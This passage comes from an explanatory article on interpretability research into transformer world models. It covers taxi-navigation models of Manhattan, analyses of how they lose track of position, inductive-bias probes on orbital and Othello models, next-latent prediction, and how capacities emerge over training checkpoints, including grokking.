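Compression is a severe test because the continuations are long. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 tokens, so a model that made independent errors at a rate of one in 2,000 tokens would fail about 70 per cent of pairs. The compression score also depends on the threshold, *ε*. In a smaller run, lowering *ε* from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raised the score from 0.46 to 0.79 and barely changed the distinction scores. With *ε* at one in a million, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the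 model accepted many illegal continuations. Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold they tried gave high scores on all three measures, though a compression score of 0.79 would have supported a milder verdict than 0.50. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a way to test such models without these thresholds.

### A map drawn from the rides

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the model's routes implied. They picked 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, had the model generate a ride for each, and fed the rides to an algorithm that starts with the real intersections and no streets. While a ride is legal, the algorithm adds the real streets that the ride uses. When the taxi makes an impossible move, the algorithm adds a made-up street, at most half a mile long in the main version, choosing the one that makes the most subsequent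 moves possible.

The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, the researchers relabelled moves in legal rides at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these corrupted rides looked much more like Manhattan.

This control makes scattered errors an unlikely explanation, but it does not test for mistakes about position. After a relabelled move, the rest of the ride still follows real streets from the taxi's true location, so the algorithm can usually account for the move by adding a short invented street. A model that has lost track of its location may make several moves that suit some other part of the city, and the algorithm will then connect the two places. A model with an accurate map that is occasionally wrong about its position could therefore produce the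 same kind of tangle of streets.

The maps also looked incoherent when Vafa and colleagues drew them from 50,000 rides between start and end points sampled the same way as in training. More than 95 per cent of those rides were valid, but a drawing accumulates every error, so it will look bad if it includes enough rides. Still, this result shows that the errors are not confined to unusual journeys.

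In the *detour test*, the researchers override some of the model's moves. A random detour substitutes any legal move, and an adversarial detour substitutes the legal move the model rates least likely. When random detours replaced 1 per cent of moves, the share of valid rides from a model trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent. That result fits Quanta Magazine's report that performance "cratered" when the researchers blocked 1 per cent of streets, but the model trained on random walks was unaffected at that rate. Its share of valid rides was still 97 per cent when random detours replaced half its moves, and it fell to 74 per cent when they replaced three quarters. When adversarial detours replaced three quarters, it was 51 per cent.

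### How the taxi loses its place

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the cause of the illegal moves using what they call the *stress test*, a set of 20,000 new rides between distant places, chosen to resemble the pairs used to reconstruct the map. The model made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of these rides. The taxi's current intersection could still be read correctly from the activations 99 per cent of the time, but a ride has dozens of moves, and an error at any one of them can make the ride illegal.

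The researchers measured the *position signal* and the *noise* at layer 18. The position signal is how far the activation extends along the direction for the true intersection. The noise is how far it typically extends along the directions for a sample of other intersections. When the signal is weak, noise can make the wrong place most active, as in the toy example with places A, B and C.

Most such slips are harmless. In a typical one, the signal is 360, and the wrong intersection has a direction similar to the true one (cosine 0.65) and the same exits. The model makes a legal move and then uses its record of recent positions to recover. When the signal falls to about 244, a less similar intersection (cosine 0.38) can become the most active, and it typically shares only a third of the true one's exits. At about 171, the most active intersection usually has nothing in common with the true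 one.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the 1,681 illegal moves into four main categories. They also removed the noise at layer 18 while keeping the true position signal, and measured how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared.

| Category | Share of illegal moves | State of the position code | Illegal probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 29% | An unrelated intersection is most active | 63% |
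| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with a partly similar direction is most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but others add support for illegal moves | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A direction that promotes stopping is active, and noise is high | 74% |

In another 6 per cent, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below one in a thousand, but random sampling happened to pick one. The remaining 0.5 per cent fitted no category.

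A case counts as a silent slip if the illegal move would be legal at any wrong intersection among the 13 highest-scoring directions. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the moves in these cases were legal at a single random intersection 32 per cent of the time, so 13 random intersections would almost always include one where the move was legal. Better evidence comes from the single most active wrong intersection, where the move was legal in 55 per cent of cases, and from the effect of clearing the noise. In give-up slips, the stopping direction is probably a symptom, since removing it barely changed the probability of an illegal move.

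The researchers also produced the failure deliberately. When they weakened the position signal and added noise in states where the model had located the taxi correctly, the model began to make illegal moves. In another experiment, they pushed 400 correct states towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the strongest setting, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48 per cent of cases, and each of these moves would have been legal at the intersection they had pushed towards. Random pushes of the same strength produced illegal moves in 12 per cent of cases. A mistaken position can therefore cause illegal moves that follow the real streets at the wrong intersection.

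### Deep in a ride and far from the goal

The position signal weakens when the goal is far away, when many other intersections have similar directions, and when the route so far is improbable. It normally strengthens as a ride goes on, but it drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go.

Origins and destinations are typically 9 moves apart in the training distribution and 32 in the stress test. Training almost never produces states that are deep in a ride and far from the goal. They make up 0.1 per cent of states in the training distribution and 5.4 per cent in the stress test, where they account for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves. The rest occur in less extreme states, so unfamiliar conditions explain much of the problem but not all of it.

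Beckmann and colleagues replaced only the destination token in 800 partial rides, moving the goal from nearby to far away, and the position signal weakened in 86.5 per cent of them. This is odd, since the destination doesn't change where the taxi is. They think the network learned this adjustment but do not know what it is for. The swap also changes how probable the route looks, so distance may not be the only cause.

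The detour test creates similar conditions. Individual forced moves do not noticeably disturb the position code, but the model's least likely move usually leads away from the goal, so repeated adversarial detours push the taxi into long, improbable rides. By move 60, it is typically about 30 moves from its destination. The same four categories of failure appear, and full corruption now accounts for 49 per cent.

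The compression test was meant to detect when a model fails to recognise that two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In all 94, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. The model failed later, as the long continuations took the taxi into difficult states.

A test with fixed routes and different goals confirmed this. For 60 pairs of 12-move routes, the compression score was 0.983 with the goal at most four moves away and 0.167 with the goal more than 60 moves away. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The starting position was readable from both routes in 419 of 420 combinations of pair and goal. A low compression score may thus be weak evidence about whether the model recognises the shared state when the continuations begin. A high score can also mislead,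 because the model may make the same wrong predictions after both routes, as an early checkpoint of a smaller taxi model did.

### Telling the network where the taxi is

If the map is good but the position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should improve the routes. Beckmann and colleagues worked out the taxi's true intersection from its moves and, after every move, added the direction for that intersection at layer 11.

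| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test, rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour test, rides that stop at the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement on the stress test is large. If the network had stored the wrong exits for many intersections, supplying the taxi's position should not have helped it choose legal ones. Most failures on the other two tests remain. Some of the remaining detour failures may be unrelated to position, since the taxi stopped in the wrong place on about 11 per cent of the rides in a larger detour run. Others may be due to noise, because the repair strengthens the correct signal without removing the competing ones.

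The repair also relies on the researchers supplying the correct position, which the network would otherwise have to work out. The experiment shows that later layers can use a clear position signal well, but not whether the network could learn to produce one in difficult rides.

### An accurate map that the model uses unreliably

Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis, but they could point to their definition. It requires the model to accept exactly the legal continuations after every history. The taxi model does not do this, even if its network contains an accurate representation. The reanalysis also confirms that the model uses its representation incorrectly on long routes, so the representation is of little use to someone who needs directions.

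The reanalysis undermines the inference from bad routes to a bad map. The definition covers everything that affects the model's outputs, so a failure could come from the map, the model's estimate of its position or its choice of move. The reconstruction algorithm cannot represent a mistaken position, so it records every error as a false street. The position readings and the repair experiment are better evidence about the source of the errors, and they favour Beckmann and colleagues' explanation.

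The taxi model's map may still be imperfect. The steering and probing tests missed some street connections, perhaps because the tests have weaknesses or because the model never learned those streets properly. The repairs also leave many failures unexplained, and some of those could involve errors in the map.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "world model". The taxi model has one if the term means accurate internal representations that the network uses, but not if it means reliably respecting the structure of the world in every situation. Choosing a definition won't settle how to fix the model. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training it on more rides that are long and still far from their goal. If they are right about the cause, this should strengthen the position signal and remove many illegal moves while leaving the map largely unchanged. If the map were incoherent instead, it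 would need correcting street by street.

### Carrying knowledge over to new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for a world model differently, by examining how a network learns something new. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out a great deal about an unfamiliar system from a few observations. A network that has learned the structure of a domain should likewise generalise from a few examples consistently with that structure.

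Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, starts with many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state. In Othello, for example, the researchers assign each board position a 0 or a 1 at random, and sequences of moves that lead to the same board get the same answer. They train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and record its predictions for new inputs. Let *m_D*(*x*) be the prediction for input *x* after training on dataset *D*, and φ(*x*) the true state. Before rescaling, the two scores are

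R-IB = P(*m_D*(*x*) = *m_D*(*x′*) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m_D*(*x*) = *m_D*(*x′*) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x′*)).

R-IB is high when the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB is high when it treats inputs with different states differently. Both scores are needed because a network that gives the same answer to every input gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. It predicted orbits extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to *m₁m₂*/*r²* under Newton's law, where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them.

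The force predictions were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

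This is good evidence that the network did not generalise in a Newtonian way. It is weaker evidence that the network had no model of orbits, because a network can predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, as Kepler's laws allow, without computing a force. The probe tests for a world model that the researcher specifies in advance, and a network may have learned a different one.

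*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used a linear function to recover the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute the distance that Newton's law requires, although it might have stored them in a form that a linear function cannot read.

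Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training, and these models learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted attention to the most recent positions, the models developed representations of Newtonian forces. The original failure therefore does not show that transformers in general cannot learn the law. It also seems to have a different cause from the taxi model's errors, since the orbit model represented space poorly, while the taxi model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position.

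The Othello results from the inductive bias probe are harder to interpret. Training on Othello games left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged, at 0.703 compared with 0.708 for an untrained network, and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. Yet when the researchers taught the trained network a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board, it reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained network. The trained network must have learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture.

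The low D-IB arises partly because the trained networks tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 between such boards and 0.625 between boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely on a coarser description than the full board. Affordance packing in the taxi model suggests another reading, since a network can group states by their legal moves and still keep them distinct.

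## Five taxi models compared

Beckmann and colleagues also computed their indicators for four other taxi models, which differ from the large one in training rides, size, length of training or what they learned to predict. Two of the four come from Vafa and colleagues. For the *shortest-path* model, they computed the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi trips. For the *noisy shortest-path* model, they lengthened the streets by random amounts to mimic traffic and computed the shortest routes on 50 such versions of the map.

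The remaining two models come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). Both are narrow networks with about 88 million weights, trained on the same random walks as the large model. One learned by ordinary next-token prediction, while the other also learned to predict its own next internal state, a method called next-latent prediction.

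| Model | Layers × width | Tokens in training data | Passes through the data | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 × 768 | 0.12 billion | until overfitting | unknown |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 × 1,600 | 1.7 billion | 5 | 8.4 billion |
| Large random walk | 48 × 1,600 | 4.7 billion | 1 | 4.7 billion |
| Small random walk | 48 × 384 | 4.7 billion | 6 | 28.4 billion |
| Small random walk, next-latent | 48 × 384 | 4.7 billion | 6 | 28.4 billion |

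For each indicator, the researchers report the layer where the model did best. They measured decoding on held-out rides of the same kind each model was trained on. A move counts as legal here if its probability is above 3 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent they used for the large model alone.

| Model | Decoding | Teleportation | Street probing | Legal moves | Compass steering error | Stress test | Detour test |
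|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Large random walk | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Small random walk | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Small random walk, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

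The stress test column gives the share of rides with only legal moves. The detour column gives the share of rides that stop at the goal when adversarial detours replace three quarters of the moves.

### A compass without a reliable position code

Both shortest-path models have a goal compass that affects their routes, and their steering errors are not much larger than those of the random-walk models. But few intersections in the shortest-path models pass the decoding and teleportation tests, and these models also score low on streets and legal moves.

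The training data may explain this. Most moves on a shortest route bring the taxi closer to its goal, so the bearing is a good guide to the next turn. Knowing every exit from an intersection is less useful, because only one of them continues the shortest route, and some streets are on hardly any shortest routes. But on a random walk any exit may come next, and a network that omits one will predict badly whenever the walk takes it.

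The compass test also requires little knowledge of the streets, because it allows only legal moves. A model that would otherwise move where there is no street can still follow the compass well.

The low indicator scores would be hard to guess from behaviour on familiar tasks. Vafa and colleagues gave the shortest-path model new pairs of start and end points from the same data, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. The model fails when detours take it off such routes, presumably because its training rides never required it to track its position after an unexpected turn.

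The shortest-path and noisy models have a weak position code. Averaged over individual scenes, the teleportation edit raised the share of correct moves from 3.8 to 26.8 per cent in the shortest-path model and from 6.3 to 31.5 per cent in the noisy one. In the three random-walk models, the share rose from below 0.1 per cent to between 82 and 87 per cent.

The low street scores partly reflect the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues fitted probes of the same design to predict the current intersection instead of the next one. At intersections left out of the fitting, these probes were over 99 per cent accurate for the random-walk models, but only 50.3 per cent accurate for the shortest-path model and 33.2 per cent for the noisy one. It is harder to predict where a street leads when the taxi's current position cannot be read from the model. But the street scores are less than half of these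 position scores, so poor position reading probably does not explain the whole shortfall.

### The choice of readout

The decoding score depends on how the researcher reads the activations. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues compared difference-in-means directions with a trained linear probe and whitened means (averages computed after rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction). They measured how well each method decoded the position and how often an edit along its directions produced the right move.

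| Readout | Position decoded | Teleportation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |
| Whitened means | 69.6% | 4.5% |
| Difference-in-means | 53.9% | 35.5% |
| No edit | – | 2.5% |

The probe was by far the best way to read the position, but edits along the difference-in-means directions succeeded most often, as they had in the large random-walk model. The probe probably read the position better because activations at the same intersection vary a lot with the rest of the journey, such as its destination. A trained probe can learn to ignore that variation, but all of it affects the comparison between a new activation and stored averages.

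The 53.9 per cent in this experiment and the 12.7 per cent in the main comparison both come from difference-in-means, but the first is an overall decoding accuracy and the second is the share of intersections that pass the indicator's 90 per cent threshold. A method that is right 95 per cent of the time at one intersection, 85 per cent at another and 72 per cent at a third has an average accuracy of 84 per cent, but only one of the three intersections passes the threshold.

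Overall accuracies from different experiments may not be comparable either. In a control for the main comparison, difference-in-means identified the shortest-path model's position only 19 per cent of the time, perhaps because the experiments used different rides or layers. The same caution applies to the teleportation figures, because the 14.9 per cent in the main table is the share of intersections where the edit works in most scenes.

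The choice of readout changes how far apart the models appear. With linear probes on the last layer, Vafa and colleagues read the current intersection with 91 per cent accuracy in the shortest-path model, 92 per cent in the noisy one and 99 per cent in the large random-walk model. These accuracies span only 8 points, whereas the same models' scores on the decoding indicator span more than 80. The shortest-path model clearly carries a good deal of information about its position, despite its low decoding score.

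Difference-in-means is still a reasonable choice, because its directions come closest to those the network uses. Even with these directions, teleportation in the shortest-path model succeeded in only about a third of scenes. So the gap between the shortest-path and random-walk models is real, although the decoding scores probably exaggerate it.

### Do the data matter most?

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that training data appear to be the most important influence on world modelling, because every random-walk model scores far better than either shortest-path model. The best evidence is the contrast between the large random-walk model and the noisy shortest-path model, which have the same architecture and training objective. The random-walk model scores 99.6 per cent on decoding against the noisy model's 17.1, and 63.1 per cent on the detour test against 0.2. Longer training does not explain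 this lead, because the noisy model processed more tokens in total, 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion.

This pair shows that the data matter a great deal, but not which property is responsible. The random walks begin at intersections chosen evenly across the map, while the shortest routes follow real taxi demand. There are also about 91 million random walks but only 31 million noisy shortest routes, each repeated five times in training. Training on 31 million random walks, also repeated five times, would separate the effect of the kind of route from that of the number of routes. Experiments with models trained on small grids also show that the kind of route matters.

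It is harder to establish whether data matter *most*, because no two of the five models differ only in size. The large random-walk model is about four times as wide as the small ones, but it also made one pass through the data instead of six and used a different batch size. The two small models are the only pair that differ mainly in training objective. Decoding scores are also so close to 100 per cent in all three random-walk models that they could hardly reveal an effect of size or objective. All five networks are transformers of a similar design, so comparing them cannot show the effect of larger changes in architecture.

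Some of the missing comparisons may still be possible. Vafa and colleagues trained a 12-layer and a 48-layer model on each of their three sets of rides, but analysed only the model in each pair that predicted held-out rides better. If the other three models still exist, computing the same indicators for them would show how the indicators vary with the training rides at each model size, and with model size for each set of rides.

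### Why the small models find their way better

The small random-walk model makes an illegal move on 3.3 per cent of stress-test rides, compared with 8.5 per cent for the large one. The two models' map scores are about equal for decoding, and the large model does better on teleportation, streets and legal moves. The small model's advantage seems to come from keeping better track of its position.

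To measure this, Beckmann and colleagues ran 1,500 stress-test rides with each random-walk model and counted *slips*, meaning steps where a wrong intersection is the most active. They also recorded how often the correct intersection became the most active again within five moves.

| Model | Steps with a slip | Recovered within five moves |
|---|---|---|
| Large random walk | 1.52% | 67.8% |
| Small random walk | 0.56% | 91.2% |
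| Small random walk, next-latent | 0.24% | 77.4% |

For rides of 60 moves, these rates amount to about one slip per ride in the large model, one every three rides in the small model and one every seven rides in the next-latent model. The next-latent model slips least but recovers less often than the other small model. Multiplying each model's slip rate by the share of slips it does not recover from gives roughly 49 lasting slips per 10,000 moves in the large model and 5 in each of the small ones. The calculation is rough because one loss of position can count as several slips and the recovery figures leave out some rides that ended early. But it fits the behavioural results, where the two small models score almost the same and the large one scores lower.

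The next-latent model slips least, even though its intersection directions are the most crowded. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 42.2 degrees in that model, 47.1 in the small model and 48.1 in the large one. Narrow networks might be expected to slip more, because they have to fit the same intersections into 384 dimensions instead of 1,600. A stronger position signal or less noise could explain why the next-latent model does not.

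Longer training may explain much of the small models' advantage. Teoh and colleagues trained them for six passes because performance had generally not levelled off after one, while the large model had only one. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge this confound, and a separate small model that they trained provides a rough check. After 45,000 updates, or roughly 2.9 billion tokens, it completed 87.0 per cent of stress-test rides legally and reached the goal on 59.5 per cent of detour rides. Both figures are slightly below the large model's scores after 4.7 billion tokens. By 300,000 updates, they had risen to 95.0 and 77.0 per cent. This suggests that the small design has no great advantage when the amount of training is similar, though nobody measured its routes at 4.7 billion tokens. A large model trained for six passes might match or overtake the small ones.

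### Predicting the next internal state

An ordinary transformer can look back at the whole ride whenever it predicts a move, so nothing in its training forces it to gather what it knows into one summary. Next-latent prediction adds such a pressure. During training, a small auxiliary network receives the transformer's final-layer activation *h_t* and the next token *x*_{*t*+1}, and predicts the transformer's next final-layer activation:

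*ĥ*_{*t*+1} = *h_t* + *f*(*h_t*, *x*_{*t*+1}).

The auxiliary network *f* cannot see the earlier moves. If the next activation depends on the taxi's position, *f* can predict it well only if *h_t* already contains that position. For the taxi models, Teoh and colleagues minimised the sum

*L*_token + *L*_state + 0.1 × *L*_agreement.

*L*_token is the usual penalty for wrong next-token predictions. *L*_state measures the distance between the predicted and actual activations. *L*_agreement measures the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from the predicted activation and those computed from the actual one. The auxiliary network also feeds its own predictions back in to predict up to eight tokens ahead. After training, the transformer works without the auxiliary network.

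The transformer could make its next activation trivially easy to predict by producing the same activation everywhere. Training on next-token prediction discourages this, since identical activations would give identical token predictions. The training algorithm also treats the actual next activation as a fixed target, so it cannot reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, *h_t* must be a *belief state*, a summary that contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. One can predict the next token from *h_t*, then the next activation from *h_t* and that token, and repeat these steps to the end of the ride without using the earlier history. Real training only approximates perfect prediction, so the proof gives a reason to expect better summaries but doesn't guarantee them.

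This might help a network learn where streets lead. Suppose the taxi is at A and goes east to B. To predict the next activation, the auxiliary network has to derive "at B" from "at A" and "east", and training pushes the transformer to represent A in a way that makes this step easy. The next-latent model scores highest on street probing, at 94.8 per cent compared with 81.9 for the small next-token model. The small next-token model that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves scored 82.6 per cent, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

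However, the street probe performs nearly the same task as the auxiliary network, since both predict a representation of the next place from the current activation and a move. A high score therefore confirms that the objective worked, but is weaker evidence that the model makes more use of its knowledge of the streets. The order of the models reverses in the steering test, where the transformer itself has to compute the next intersection. The correct intersection was among the top five for 17.5 per cent of streets in the next-latent model, 39.7 per cent in the small next-token model and 93.5 per cent in the large one. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more because the steering test uses an artificial prompt, but only one of the two tests supports the next-latent model's advantage on streets.

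The benefits for navigation are also uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found that next-latent prediction raised the share of valid rides from 85 to 95 per cent when random detours replaced three quarters of the moves. Their test was easier than the original, with goals at most 50 moves away instead of 100. A model trained to predict several future tokens at once also reached 95 per cent, so the improvement did not require predicting internal states. With the adversarial detours that Beckmann and colleagues used, next-latent prediction improved the result only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent. On the stress test, the next-latent model scored 0.6 points higher than the small next-token model, a smaller gap than the 1.7 points between the two small next-token models, one of which trained for longer.

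## One taxi model followed through training

Indicators computed on a finished network show which capacities it has. Researchers can find out when the network acquired them by computing the same indicators on checkpoints from its training run. Such studies follow the example of the 2023 experiment on addition modulo 113, where a circuit had formed before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped.

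### Hidden progress in a network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this late jump, known as grokking, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The circuit, which adds by rotation, works at several frequencies. For each frequency, a whole number *k*, let *w_k* = 2π*k*/113, so that the number *a* becomes the angle *w_k a*. To add *a* and *b*, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score close to

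Σ *α_k* cos(*w_k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where the sum runs over the few frequencies that the network uses and each *α_k* is a fitted weight. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would produce near ties. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two waves together rule it out. The main network used five frequencies.

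The researchers used these key frequencies to define two scores based on loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the waves at the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls when the rotation method begins to give correct answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only those waves are removed. It rises when the network comes to depend on rotation for answers it had memorised.

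| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 passes, the network's test loss on new sums hardly changed, while both internal scores did. Because test loss is continuous, the delay was not just an effect of marking each answer right or wrong.

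Four more networks that differed from the main one only in their random seed went through the same phases. All five finished memorising at around 1,400 passes, but the later phases came at different times. The networks also used different frequencies, so the researchers had to analyse each finished network before they could score its checkpoints. They report broadly similar curves from a variant that skips this analysis and takes the largest excluded loss over all 56 possible frequencies. None of their measures could predict when the test loss would drop.

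This network had one layer and a task with a known solution, and later work has tried to rely on less prior knowledge. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the restricted and excluded measures to another task, but can apply them directly only because the correct rule is a known checkerboard pattern on a 48-by-48 grid. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the task, but they are harder to interpret. The overall size of the weights is a simpler signal, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that it usually changes when performance on new examples improves, or later, which makes it a poor early warning.

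Grokking may be a special case. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it appears outside algorithmic tasks only when researchers start training with weights far larger than usual. But internal changes can precede behavioural ones without grokking, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from language models. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns matching the grammar of sentences formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual learning, shortly before rapid improvement. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective, because researchers analyse the finished mechanism and then look for it in saved checkpoints. The taxi study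 has the same limitation.

### Twelve checkpoints

Beckmann and colleagues trained the small random-walk model themselves and measured twelve of its checkpoints, from step 50 to the end of the run at step 300,000, or about 20 billion tokens. Four of these checkpoints show the main changes.

| Measurement | Step 1,500 | Step 10,000 | Step 45,000 | Step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete legal-move sets | 86.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
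| Compass error | 24.6° | 19.4° | 19.1° | 18.3° |
| Intersections decoded (90% threshold) | 8.8% | 71.1% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works | 32.6% | 53.1% | 66.7% | 88.1% |
| Street probing | 20.5% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| Stress test, rides with only legal moves | 3.3% | 48.5% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Detour test, rides that stop at the goal | 4.0% | 29.0% | 59.5% | 77.0% |

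By step 1,500, half a per cent of the way through training, the legal-move and compass scores were already close to their final values. The compass score had made about nine tenths of its eventual improvement over guessing. But fewer than one intersection in ten passed the decoding test, and almost every ride in the stress test included an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that navigation abilities (legal moves and goal direction) matured before localisation abilities (decoding and teleportation).

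This is a different process from grokking. The adding network was trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, and memorised them before it learned a general method. If the taxi model was trained on the same 4.7 billion tokens as the other random-walk models, no ride was repeated until after step 70,000. Most of the changes in the table had happened by then, so in that case they can't be a shift away from memorised rides.

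### From groups of places to single places

The network represented legal moves long before it could reliably identify the intersection. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that it first groups intersections by their legal moves and then learns to distinguish the intersections within each group.

The training task makes this plausible. Suppose two intersections have the same exits, north and east. A network that treats them as the same place can still predict which next moves are legal, but it may make mistakes one move later, because the two streets north may lead to intersections with different exits. Learning to group intersections by their exits therefore improves predictions immediately, while telling apart the intersections within a group mainly helps with later moves.

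The measurements of affordance packing fit this account, since the groups persist while the differences between their members grow. At step 50, 32.2 per cent of intersections had a direction closest to the average for their own legal-move group. The share rose to 87.1 per cent at step 1,500 and 98.3 per cent at step 10,000, then fell to 89.0 per cent by the end. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour grew from 4.4 degrees at step 50 to 25.1 degrees at step 1,500 and 46.4 degrees at the end. One dimension held 90 per cent of the variance among the directions at step 50, but it took 76 dimensions to do so at step 1,500 and 204 at the end.

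The packing score was already 32.2 per cent at step 50, even though the researchers could read the complete legal moves for only 2.4 per cent of intersections, fewer than the 9.6 per cent they would get by always guessing the most common set. Much of that early score probably arises because each group's average includes the intersection under test. The later rise is much too large for this to explain.

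The measurements are also biased towards the proposed order. There are 104 sets of legal moves but more than 4,000 intersections, so identifying the right set is easier than identifying the right intersection. The legal-move score also uses the average activation over many visits to an intersection, while decoding uses a single one. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual rides, so a weak code could pass the legal-move test and fail the decoding test. Reading the legal moves from single activations would make the comparison fairer. Checking which intersections the early network confuses would also help. If the network is grouping intersections by their legal moves, most of its mistakes at step 1,500 should be between intersections with the same set.

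Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the early capacities may provide a foundation for learning the precise map. The order alone cannot establish this, because one capacity may come before another without contributing to it. Other researchers have tested such claims by interfering with training. In the language-model example above, suppressing the early attention patterns delayed the improvement in grammar. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture of transformers so that they could more easily form a circuit that continues repeated sequences. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. A comparable experiment on the taxi model would penalise it early in training for using similar directions to represent intersections with the same exits, then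 check whether this delays accurate localisation.

One part of localisation, updating earlier positions, seems to have been present as soon as the network could track its position at all. At step 700, the researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations 27 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 3 per cent when they removed the information about past positions, but did not change when they removed a random part of the activations of the same size. At step 1,500, removing past positions lowered accuracy from 51 to 2 per cent. These checkpoints show no sign of an earlier stage in which the network calculated its position by adding up all the moves.

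### How the threshold moves the date

The decoding indicator's 90 per cent threshold affects when localisation appears to develop. If accuracy at every intersection rose from 60 to 95 per cent between two checkpoints, the score would jump from 0 to 100 with a 90 per cent threshold but stay at 100 with a 50 per cent threshold.

In the taxi run, too, the threshold affected when localisation seemed to develop. At step 3,000, only 21.8 per cent of intersections passed the 90 per cent threshold, but 80.4 per cent passed a 50 per cent one. At step 5,000, the shares were 40.4 and 96.6 per cent. With the stricter threshold, localisation seems to develop mostly after step 5,000, but with the looser one it is nearly complete by then. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends measuring accuracy at several thresholds for this reason, and warns that a sudden change in a score does not prove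 a sudden change in the network.

We can compare the timing by finding when each measurement reached half of its final value (for the compass, half of its final improvement over guessing).

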